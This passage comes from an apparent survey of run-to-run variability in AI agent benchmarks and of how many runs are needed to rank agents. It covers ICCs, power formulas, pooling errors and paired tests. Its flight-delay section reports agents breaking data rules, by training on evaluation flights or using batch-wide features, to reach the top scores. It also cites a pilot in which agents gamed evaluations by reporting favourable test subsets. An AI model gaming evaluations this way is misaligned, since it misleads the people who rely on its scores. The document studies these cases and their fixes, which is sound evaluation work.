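All the models in the 64-attempt experiment date from 2025 or earlier. One of them, the dedicated research agent o4-mini deep research, made eight attempts at each GAIA question. It scored 40.0% with an ICC of 0.621, and Mustahsan and colleagues suggest that more deliberate reasoning may make results steadier. But its within-task variance on GAIA works out to about 0.096, compared with 0.066 for GPT-5. On 100 FRAMES questions its variance was about 0.067, so the evidence is mixed.

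In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on the same 165 GAIA questions. They allowed ten minutes per question and graded by exact match, which avoids noise from a model grader. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on a question. This equals 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p). Multiplying the average of p(1 − p) by 5/4, to correct for having only five attempts, gives an estimate of within-task variance.

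The table does this for four of the 15 agents in the results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Correct | Outcome consistency | Within-task variance | Standard deviation of one run | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.70 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 0.13 | 2.8 | 0.42 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.56 |

Three of these agents have equally steady scores but ICCs from 0.56 to 0.77. The agent with the highest score has a lower ICC than the one that scored 68.5%, although its results vary no more between attempts. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were more consistent on harder questions, which they attribute to consistent failure. GPT-4o's low within-task variance on Level 3 fits this explanation.

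Counting only right and wrong answers can miss some of the variation. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions from DeepSearchQA, a set of difficult research questions. Two attempts at the same question gave different answers 62% of the time. The agent was right in only 24% of attempts, so at most 36% of pairs had one right and one wrong answer. In at least a quarter of all pairs, the agent therefore gave two different wrong answers.

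Zhai and colleagues also tested whether early randomness matters more than late randomness, which the SWE-bench trajectories could not establish. On 20 questions from another set, they kept the temperature at 0 except in one part of the agent at one step. Two attempts at the same question gave different answers 51–55% of the time when the randomness came at the first step, and 32–35% when it came at the third. Early randomness did not consistently make answers less accurate.

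They then had the agent write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format and, early on, keep only the search queries that appeared in several drafts. On DeepSearchQA, this reduced the share of differing answers from 62% to 38%, while accuracy rose from 24% to 36%.

Two studies from November 2026 show that newer agents still vary from run to run. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, the within-task variance was 0.054 for DeepSeek and Gemini and 0.125 for GPT and Claude. GPT and Claude were the leading agents and solved about half of the worlds, the success rate at which this variance can be largest.

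*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse the same financial data three times. Two runs reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Run-to-run variation made up 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance of a single decision, giving ICCs of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54. Sol's runs disagreed only slightly more often than Opus's, but its ICC was much lower.

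## One machine-learning task repeated 52 times

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 attempts at a single task, in which a coding agent improves a program that predicts flight delays. Each attempt gets a score on a continuous scale, so readers can see how much better or worse one attempt was than another. Bjarnason and colleagues instead recorded a pass or a fail on each of 500 repair tasks.

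### Improving a flight-delay predictor

The agent starts with a working script that trains an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The model uses eight facts about each flight, such as the airline, the route and the departure time. The agent can change how the script prepares the data and trains the model. The agent has 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006 for evaluation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then score the final script on a holdout of another million flights from 2006, which the agent never sees.

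The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model rates a random late flight as riskier than a random on-time flight. Suppose a model gives two late flights risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and two on-time flights 0.5 and 0.3. It ranks the late flight higher in three of the four pairings of a late flight with an on-time one, so its AUC is 0.75. *Aeolus* (2025), which describes another set of flight data, explains that a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The starting script scores 0.7148.

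The departure time in the data is when the flight actually left, although the task description wrongly called it the scheduled time. The scores therefore don't measure how well anyone could forecast delays. This does not affect comparisons between agents, because they all had the same data.

In each attempt, the agent may run up to 40 experiments. Each experiment trains and evaluates one version of the script and may last up to 120 seconds. The agent's Python programs may use a total of 18,000 seconds of processor time (five hours on a single core). The language model's computation does not count towards this limit.

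A pairing is one harness combined with one model. The attempts came from three studies:

| Study | Harnesses | Models | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six, including Claude Code and Codex | Six | 3 per pairing, plus 8 from an unfinished set: 116 |
| 2 | pi, OpenCode, Hermes | GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 per pairing: 312 |
| 3 | pi, OpenCode, Hermes | GLM-5.3 | 52 per pairing: 156 |

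### More variation within pairings than between them

The table shows the results of Study 2, without ten attempts that broke the task's rules.

| Pairing | Average AUC | Standard deviation | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
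| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. The intraclass correlation is about 0.085, so differences between pairings account for less than a tenth of the variance in scores. Telling these pairings apart with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 43 attempts per pairing, by the averaging formula used for the scientific coding tasks.

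Almost none of the spread comes from the scoring. Each score has a standard error of about 0.0005 because the holdout contains a limited number of flights, and retraining the same script changed its score by only about 0.0002.

Some of the spread is related to how much computing the agent did. Within a pairing, attempts that used more of the processor budget tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.55). The 95 attempts that used less than a quarter of the budget still ran all 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computing. The correlation does not prove that more computing would have raised their scores, since an agent may also continue because its search is already going well.

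### Why three attempts could not rank the pairings

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared harnesses on the same model by averaging three attempts from each. Across all possible draws from the recorded attempts, the weaker harness had the higher average 28–44% of the time.

The averages and standard deviations in the table are enough to reproduce these figures. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi leads OpenCode by 0.0053. The difference between two three-attempt averages has a standard deviation of

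√((0.0125² + 0.0096²) / 3) = 0.0091.

The lead is only 0.58 of this standard deviation, so 28% of a normal distribution centred on the lead is below zero. The same calculation gives 44% for the lead of 0.0015 between pi and Hermes on the same model.

Study 1 ran only three attempts per pairing, so it could easily have produced a misleading ranking. On four of its six models, the gap between the best and worst harness averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between one harness's best and worst attempts. Six equally good harnesses would give a ratio of about 0.9 by chance.

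The number of attempts a comparison needs depends on the ratio of the noise (the standard deviation within a pairing) to the difference. By a standard approximation, the number of attempts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is 16 times the square of this ratio, so halving the difference quadruples the number of attempts.

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Noise divided by difference | Attempts needed for each |
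|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst pairings in Study 2 | 0.0095 | 1.1 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Best and worst harnesses on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 1.6 | 39 |
| Best and worst harnesses on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 2.0 | 66 |
| Best and worst harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 2.7 | 113 |

The often-quoted range of 39 to 113 attempts is therefore the number needed to detect the widest gap between harnesses on each model. Ranking all the harnesses would take far more. Detecting the 0.0015 difference between pi and Hermes on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash would take about 800 attempts with each harness, although few teams would care about a difference that small.

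The same problem arises in research on training agents. In one experiment, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) repeated the same training update five times and got success rates from 0 to 86%. With a standard deviation of about 30 points, a true gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss in 33–44% of single comparisons.

### A better model that often loses

In Study 3, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, a difference of 7.1 standard errors. But in a comparison of one attempt with each model, GLM-5.3 Flash scored higher 28% of the time.

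Both results follow from an average difference of 0.0091 between the models and a standard deviation of about 0.011 among individual attempts. With about 150 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.011 × √(2/150) = 0.0013, about a seventh of the difference itself. With one attempt per model, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.011 × √2 = 0.0155. The average difference is 0.59 times that, so the smaller model wins more than a quarter of the time. Running more attempts makes the averages more certain while individual attempts vary as much as before. With eight attempts per model, the smaller one would come out ahead about 5% of the time.

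The gain also depended on the harness. It was 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode. The smaller model won 15% of single comparisons with pi, 33% with Hermes and 35% with OpenCode. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had not planned to compare these gains, so they treat the pattern as something to test again.

### Rule-breaking attempts at the top

Ten of the 312 attempts in Study 2 broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Without those ten, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

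Five of the ten added the evaluation flights to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. None of them trained on the holdout, but they used twice as many training flights as the rules allow, half of them from the same year as the holdout. Their high scores may therefore reflect a real improvement from prohibited data.

The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights they had to score, and got between 0.7116 and 0.8036. For example, a script might count how many flights in the batch leave from the same airport. Its prediction for one flight then depends on which other flights are in the batch, so the method may not work for someone who wants a prediction for a single flight.

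Attempts that train on the evaluation flights are rare, but choosing the highest score makes them much more likely to be selected. With Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash, 4 of 52 attempts did this, and all four beat every attempt that followed the rules. A team using this pairing would get at least one such attempt 21% of the time with three attempts and 55% of the time with ten. The selection would be even more biased in practice, because the team would compare scores on the evaluation flights, which the models from these attempts were trained on.

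The problem is hard to see in the typical result, because the median best-of-three score across all pairings is 0.7499 with the rule-breaking attempts and 0.7493 without them. A team therefore has to check each candidate before accepting it, even if the scores look normal on average. It could check candidates from the highest score down and stop at the first program that follows the rules, which gives the same choice as checking all of them first.

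Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka searched every final script for the two kinds of violation and read the code wherever the search found something. They could have missed other kinds. They suggest preventing the problem by giving agents only a score on the evaluation flights, not the answers. One test for the second kind is to change the other flights in a batch and check whether a given flight's prediction changes.

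*Automating ML for Science* describes a similar fix. In a pilot study, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test data. For the main experiments, the researchers withheld the test data, had a separate agent calculate the scores, and had another inspect each attempt. The inspections found no cheating.

### Choosing a program is easier than ranking agents

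Three attempts are too few to rank the pairings but enough to get a better program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated a team that makes several attempts, rejects any that break the rules, and keeps the one with the best evaluation score. The table shows how the chosen program did on the holdout.

| Attempts | Median AUC | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
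| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

With three attempts, the median rises by 0.0081. The 5th percentile rises by more than the 95th, so the main benefit is protection against a bad attempt.

Choosing a program takes fewer attempts than ranking pairings because the program no longer changes. The team can measure it on 100,000 evaluation flights with a standard error of about 0.0015, a small fraction of the spread between attempts. Within a pairing, the evaluation and holdout scores rank the programs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99). Ranking pairings means predicting future attempts, and an average of three attempts has a standard error of 0.0062, which is larger than any of the gaps between harnesses on the two Study 2 models.

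Although variation between runs makes ranking difficult, it is also the reason to repeat a task and keep the best result. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts is typically about 0.8 standard deviations above the median, which would be 0.0088 here. Repetition doesn't help an agent that gives the same result every time, as GPT-6 Astra nearly did in the desktop tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

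Running a cheaper model several times can also replace a single run of a more expensive one. The median best-of-three score with GLM-5.3 Flash was 0.7473, nearly the same as the 0.7482 from a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices, three attempts with Flash cost about $1.90 and one with GLM-5.3 about $9.50. This works only when a team can reliably score the attempts, which it often could not do for a research question or an office workflow.

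### Flights from 2007

Much of the improvement was specific to 2006. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the programs from Studies 2 and 3 and tested them on a million flights from 2007.

| | 2006 holdout | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting script | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Gap between best and worst pairings in Study 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Median standard deviation within a pairing | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
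| Gain from best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the average gain remained on the 2007 flights. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 scored below the starting script on those flights, though none had on the 2006 holdout. A likely explanation is that the agents kept whatever changes worked on the 2006 evaluation flights, including some that suited only that year, but the study did not test this.

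The results for 2007 are less noisy, but the pairings are harder to tell apart because the differences between them shrank even more. The noise is 2.9 times the gap between the best and worst pairings, so detecting that gap would take about 130 attempts per pairing instead of 20. Within a pairing, the rank correlation between the programs' 2006 and 2007 scores was only 0.38, so the best program for 2006 was often not the best for 2007. However, seven of the ten highest scores in Study 2 still came from rule-breaking attempts.

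### What a pass mark would hide

A pass/fail grade can make these attempts look perfectly consistent. If passing meant beating the starting script on the 2006 holdout, every attempt in Study 2 that followed the rules would pass, and the within-task variance would be zero. If the pass mark were 0.76, four of the six pairings in Study 2 would fail every time. A pass mark at the median preserves the most information, but detecting a small difference with it would still take about 57% more attempts than with the raw scores, if scores follow a bell curve.

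*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same loss of information over many tasks. Sixteen agents were each asked to speed up 32 scientific programs without changing what the programs compute. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, so correctness barely separated the agents. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 programs right and cut running time by an average of 37.9%, while Kimi K3 got 28 right but cut running time by 42.5%.

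Continuous scores can also contain more measurement noise than the flight scores do. Liu and colleagues rescored finished programs and found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Complete new runs had standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Measurement noise therefore accounts for about a third of the variance for GPT-6 Astra, though three runs give only a rough estimate. Some of the measurement noise came from programs whose numerical error was close to the permitted limit, so they passed one check and failed the next.

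The spread also depends on the choice of scale. A program that runs twice as fast saves 50% of the running time, one that runs ten times as fast saves 90%, and one that runs a hundred times as fast saves 99%. On a scale of time saved, speedups of 10 and 100 are therefore only 9 points apart, while speedups of 1 and 2 are 50 points apart.

A model with a higher continuous score can be worse for a particular use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka give the example of a team that can review only the 5,000 riskiest of a million cases, 1% of which are positive. A model with an AUC of 0.7695 would find 562 positive cases, while one with an AUC of 0.7471 would find 603.

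### One task on hosted models

An experiment on one task can measure the variation on that task precisely, but not how much to expect on another. *Automating ML for Science* ran the same agent four times on each of six benchmarks, and the standard deviation of its improvement ranged from 0.3 percentage points on two of them to 19.6 on PFDelta. The figure of 39 to 113 attempts is also specific to this experiment, because it depends on the task and on how similar the three harnesses are. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose those harnesses because they had the highest averages in Study 1, which could make them more alike than three chosen at random.

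The language models ran on outside companies' servers, and the companies may have changed their software or how they routed requests during the study, which would have contributed to the measured variation. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the same open model got different scores on a mathematics exam depending on which company hosted it, even after averaging 32 runs.

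This matters most for the comparison between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, because their attempts ran a day apart. A server change is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 attempts had the same average to four decimal places, and when Study 1 ran both models on the same day, the larger one led by 0.0075. But that lead was only 1.7 standard errors, with eight attempts for one model and nine for the other.

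## How many runs a stable success rate needs

The number of runs needed depends on what the score is for. Telling configurations apart on the scientific coding tasks took about five attempts, comparing harnesses on the flight-delay task took 39 to 113, and the ICC on GAIA stabilized after 8 to 32. These numbers don't apply to other benchmarks or questions, but the formulas behind them do if the experimenter has an estimate of s, the run-to-run standard deviation.

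### One score on a fixed list

Suppose an experimenter only wants to know an agent's success rate on the tasks in one benchmark. The average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of s/√n. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the margin of error is h = 1.96s/√n. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 s / h)².

The standard deviation between runs on SWE-bench Verified is typically 1.5 points, so estimating the average success rate to within ±1 point at 95% confidence requires nine runs, and ±2 points requires three. On a benchmark of 66 tasks with an average within-task variance of 0.1, the standard deviation is √(0.1/66), or 3.9 points, so even ±2 points requires 15 runs.

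The smaller benchmark needs more runs but not more attempts. Since s² is the average within-task variance v divided by the number of tasks N, the total number of attempts is

nN = 3.84 v / h²,

with h written as a fraction. The number of tasks cancels out. If v is 0.1, a margin of ±2 points takes about 960 attempts, which is 15 runs of 66 tasks or two runs of 500.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

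Estimating s from whole-run scores takes many runs. After three runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. After 20 runs, the range is still 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, repeats a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs from research on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, but for most agent benchmarks a pilot of that size would cost more than the experiment.

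Counting the tasks whose results differ between two runs gives an estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation, s, with far fewer runs than using total scores. If s is 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, about 112 tasks will differ, which is enough to estimate s to within about 5%. Matching that precision with total scores would take more than 200 runs. On the 66-task benchmark, only about 13 tasks would differ, so the error would be about 14%, the same as with total scores from 27 runs.

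The pilot doesn't have to repeat every task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a budget of 1,100 outputs for 880 coding tasks. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs disagree on 44 of those 220 tasks, for example, v is 44/(2 × 220) = 0.1, and the success rate from a single run over all 880 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points.

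They also prove that a single run of each task cannot provide this information, even when its score is exactly right, because it doesn't show whether a second attempt would have ended the same way. In their tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, repeating a random subset gave narrower confidence intervals than sampling outputs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The models gave single answers and used no tools, but the method needs only pass/fail results, so it should work for agents too.

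### Detecting a difference between two agents

The difference between two agents' averages over n runs each has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because chance pushes the observed value below the threshold as often as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference d has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger:

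d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n), so n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 80% is the statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. The first three columns of runs in the table reproduce Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation for the lowest, median and highest spread in their experiment. The last column applies the formula to Claude Opus 5.5's spread on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| True difference | s = 0.7 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.8 | s = 3.5 |
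|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 193 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 49 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent. Raising the power to 95% increases this to 15 runs each, while keeping 80% power but using a stricter significance level of 1% increases it to 14.

Such comparisons take a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for the 80 runs they hosted themselves, or about 44 GPU hours per run. At that rate, detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 800 GPU hours, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about 3,150.

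The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the experimenter already knows s. The bell curve is a reasonable assumption when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested it on all twelve of their setups and found a significant departure in one, which could easily happen by chance in twelve tests. Knowing s matters more when there are few runs. With s at 1.5 points and two runs of each agent, the experimenter has a 91% chance of detecting a 5-point difference if s is known, but only about 45% if s has to be estimated from the same four scores. The entries of one to three runs therefore make sense only if the experimenter already has an estimate of s, from a pilot or from individual tasks.

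### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the experimenter can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and analyse the differences. Miller recommends this because models tend to do badly on the same questions, and subtraction removes the variation caused by that shared difficulty.

A paired analysis can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to support claims about tasks in general. In Miller's example, each model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. If the experimenter could observe those probabilities directly, detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions with a paired analysis and about 1,450 without one. With one pass/fail attempt per question, the numbers rise to about 3,900 and 4,400. The saving shrinks from a third to a ninth because luck in individual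 attempts is independent between the models, so subtracting one model's results from the other's does not remove it.

On a fixed task list, pairing by task does not reduce the number of runs in the table above, because task difficulty is the same in every run and so does not contribute to s. Pairing is still useful when there is only one run of each agent. Suppose that out of 500 tasks, agent A solves 45 that B fails, and B solves 30 that A fails, so A leads by 3 points. If both agents solve about half the tasks, treating their scores as separate samples gives the difference a standard error of 3.2 points. The paired calculation gives √(45 + 30)/500, or 1.7 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 75 tasks that exactly one agent solved and gives a p-value of about 0.1.

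Even the paired standard error overstates the run-to-run noise. If the agents solve a task with probabilities p_A and p_B, they have opposite results with probability

p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) + (p_A − p_B)².

The last term comes from lasting differences in what the agents can do, which would reappear in every run. Separating that term from the noise requires running each agent more than once.

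One of Jarmak's experiments shows how a single run can mislead. On five coding tasks scored from 0 to 1, one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, and the whole gap came from one task, where the lead was 0.3. After three runs of each configuration, the average lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the two configurations had identical scores on that task.

Pairing also requires both agents to start from exactly the same task. In another experiment, one configuration received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original, so Jarmak treated the planned pairing as invalid.

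### The pooling error

As on SWE-rebench V2, treating T attempts at each of n tasks as nT independent results gives a margin of error that is too wide for the success rate on those particular tasks and too narrow for the success rate on tasks in general.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports data showing both errors at once. Nguyen ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 issues from public Python projects, then repeated the whole session. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts. Across the eight attempts at each issue, it never solved 83 of the issues and always solved 10, so only the remaining 35 contributed to the observed noise.

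| What the score of one session stands for | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These 128 tasks | 1.0 points |
| 512 supposedly independent results | 1.75 points |
| Similar tasks in general | 3.0 points |

The pooled figure is wrong by a factor of about 1.75 in either direction. With T attempts per task and an intraclass correlation of ICC, pooling makes the margin for a fixed list of tasks too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ICC) and the margin for tasks in general too narrow by √(1 + (T − 1)·ICC). *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, found an ICC of 0.48 in its pilot, so with five attempts per task, a pooled margin for tasks in general would be too narrow by a factor of 1.7. It avoids this by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does the same for 15 tasks with five attempts each, and reports that intervals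 based on single attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a different, incorrect rule, which multiplies the margin by √k when there are k runs per task. More runs cannot make an average less certain, but under this rule five runs would widen the margin from ±4.3 points to ±9.6 in the guide's example of 500 tasks and a 40% success rate.

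Tasks from one software project or application tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found standard errors up to three times larger after accounting for such groups. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), confidence intervals that ignore the grouping can miss the true value more than half the time.

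The same result can be strong evidence of a gain on a benchmark's own tasks but weaker evidence of a gain on other projects. Nguyen tested a modified agent that succeeded in 118 of 512 attempts, compared with 97 for the original, a gain of 4.1 points. That is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from run-to-run noise, so the modified agent is very probably better on the 128 tasks tested. But a test that treated the 19 software projects as the units of analysis gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above the 0.025 threshold Nguyen had set in advance, so the gain might not carry over to other projects.

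### More tasks or more attempts

For a claim about tasks in general, adding tasks is nearly always better than repeating the same ones. The table divides 400 attempts in three ways, using Miller's evenly spread success probabilities.

| Division of 400 attempts | Standard error, these tasks | Standard error, tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 tasks, 4 attempts each | 2.0 | 3.5 |
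| 10 tasks, 40 attempts each | 2.0 | 9.4 |

All three divisions measure their own tasks equally well, but ten tasks are a poor sample of a whole field, however many times the agent attempts them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget mainly on more questions and more ways of wording them.

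Once the agent has attempted every task in the benchmark, repeating tasks is the only way left to measure its success rate more precisely, and the benefit of further repeats soon shrinks. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 6.6.

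New tasks also cost money to write and check. If creating a task costs as much as c attempts, the variance for a given budget is lowest with about

T = √(c × within-task variance / between-task variance)

attempts per task. In Miller's example the within-task variance is twice the between-task variance, so if a new task costs as much as 50 attempts, the best plan is ten attempts at each task. If suitable tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, one attempt each is best.

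Estimating the success rate on one particular task also requires repeated runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, gives a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points after 10 attempts at a task with a success rate near 50%, and about ±10 points after 100 attempts.

### Benchmarks with few tasks

The formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approach a bell curve. With few tasks, this approximation can be badly wrong. For example, if an agent attempts 20 tasks once each and solves them all, the usual formula gives a success rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero.

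Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with a known success rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and always has some width. For 20 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

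The Wilson interval assumes results are independent, so it suits one attempt at each of many unrelated tasks. Applying it to 20 tasks with five attempts each would repeat the pooling error. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups and found that, with little data, the usual formula gave intervals that were too narrow even when corrected for grouping. They recommend a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group. Repeated attempts at a small set of tasks have the same structure, with each task as a group.

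### Disturbances that affect a whole run

Shared conditions, such as a slow server during one evening's Terminal-Bench runs, can also make two equal agents look different.

For example, suppose s is 1.5 points when conditions are constant, and changes in conditions from day to day shift the score by a standard deviation of 1 point. An experimenter runs agent A nine times on Monday and agent B nine times on Tuesday. The standard test accounts only for the variation within each day, so two equally good agents will appear significantly different 38% of the time instead of 5%. If both agents run side by side each day, the shift cancels out of the difference as long as it affects them equally. Spreading these runs over several days also shows whether one agent's lead depends on the conditions.

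*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) contains a rare measurement of run-to-run variation, although not on an agent benchmark. It used 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A Gemini model wrote candidate programs, and an automated search modified them, sometimes with the model's help. Eight runs with the same starting programs and random seed solved between 63.3 and 68.3 puzzles, counting partial credit, with a standard deviation of 1.86 puzzles. The scores of 23 puzzles changed between runs.

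Repeats within one run varied by only about 0.9 puzzles. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.63 to an offset that all repeats within a run share. Averaging three repeats from one run therefore reduces the error only from 1.86 to 1.71 puzzles, while averaging three separate runs would reduce it to 1.07.

This offset could arise without a disturbance that affects many puzzles at once. If the 23 unstable puzzles varied independently, the standard deviation of the total could be as high as 2.4, which is more than the experiment found. The solver also had no tools and no changing environment, so the size of the offset is weak evidence about agents.

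The warning about repeats that reuse earlier work does carry over to agents. Four repetitions from one saved set of starting programs had a standard deviation of 0.19 puzzles, compared with 2.24 across three fresh sets. Someone who restarts an agent from a saved checkpoint, or reuses stored responses for its first steps, could underestimate the spread just as badly.

A similar problem occurs when researchers retrain a language system, because each training run affects every test item. Jarmak cites Reimers and Gurevych (2018), who compared single scores from identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of cases.

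Comparing the spread of whole-run scores with the spread estimated from individual tasks can reveal a shared disturbance, though it revealed no large one on SWE-bench Verified. With ten runs, the whole-run spread must be about 1.4 times the task-based estimate before the gap is unlikely to be chance, so the check detects only large disturbances. Nguyen's two sessions with the unchanged agent differed by 1.2 points, within the 1.4 points expected from independent noise. Shared disturbances are therefore a reason to schedule runs carefully, but the available data do not suggest that they cause most of the noise on agent benchmarks.

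### Rules fixed in advance

Checking the results after every run and stopping once one agent is significantly ahead saves money but makes false positives more likely. If an experimenter tests after each of ten runs at the 5% level, two equally good agents will appear different about 19% of the time. The number of runs should therefore depend only on the pilot's estimate of the spread and on the smallest difference that would matter for the decision. An experimenter who wants to stop early needs a stricter threshold for the intermediate checks, chosen before the first run.

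Choosing the best of several variants causes a similar bias. Nguyen ran three comparisons of modified versions of the coding agent against the original, using two attempts at each of 48 tasks, and retested the leading version on new tasks.

| Modified versions compared | Winner's lead in the first comparison | Lead on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 1.0 points | −0.39 points |
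| 2 | 5.2 points | 4.10 points |

In the first comparison, which used 96 attempts per version, the difference between two versions had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If all five modified versions had been as good as the original, the best of them would still have beaten it by 2.4 points on average. Nguyen estimates that ranking the versions properly would take about 830 attempts per version. It takes fewer attempts to use a small comparison to discard broken versions, then test one candidate on new tasks under a rule written down beforehand.

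That second test can still be too small. Before testing the third candidate, Nguyen estimated that the experiment would detect a true gain of 3.45 points, the smallest that would count as a success, only about half the time. The result is therefore best described as "not confirmed", which does not mean that the change had no effect.

### Extra attempts on unstable tasks

When the task list is fixed, an experimenter can save attempts by repeating mainly the tasks whose results vary. If task i has success probability p_i and is attempted n_i times, the variance of the average score over N tasks is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i, divided by N². For a given total number of attempts, this variance is lowest when n_i is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)). If 400 of 500 tasks always end the same way and the other 100 succeed half the time, putting nearly all the repeats into those 100 cuts the variance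 to about a fifth of what equal repeats would give.

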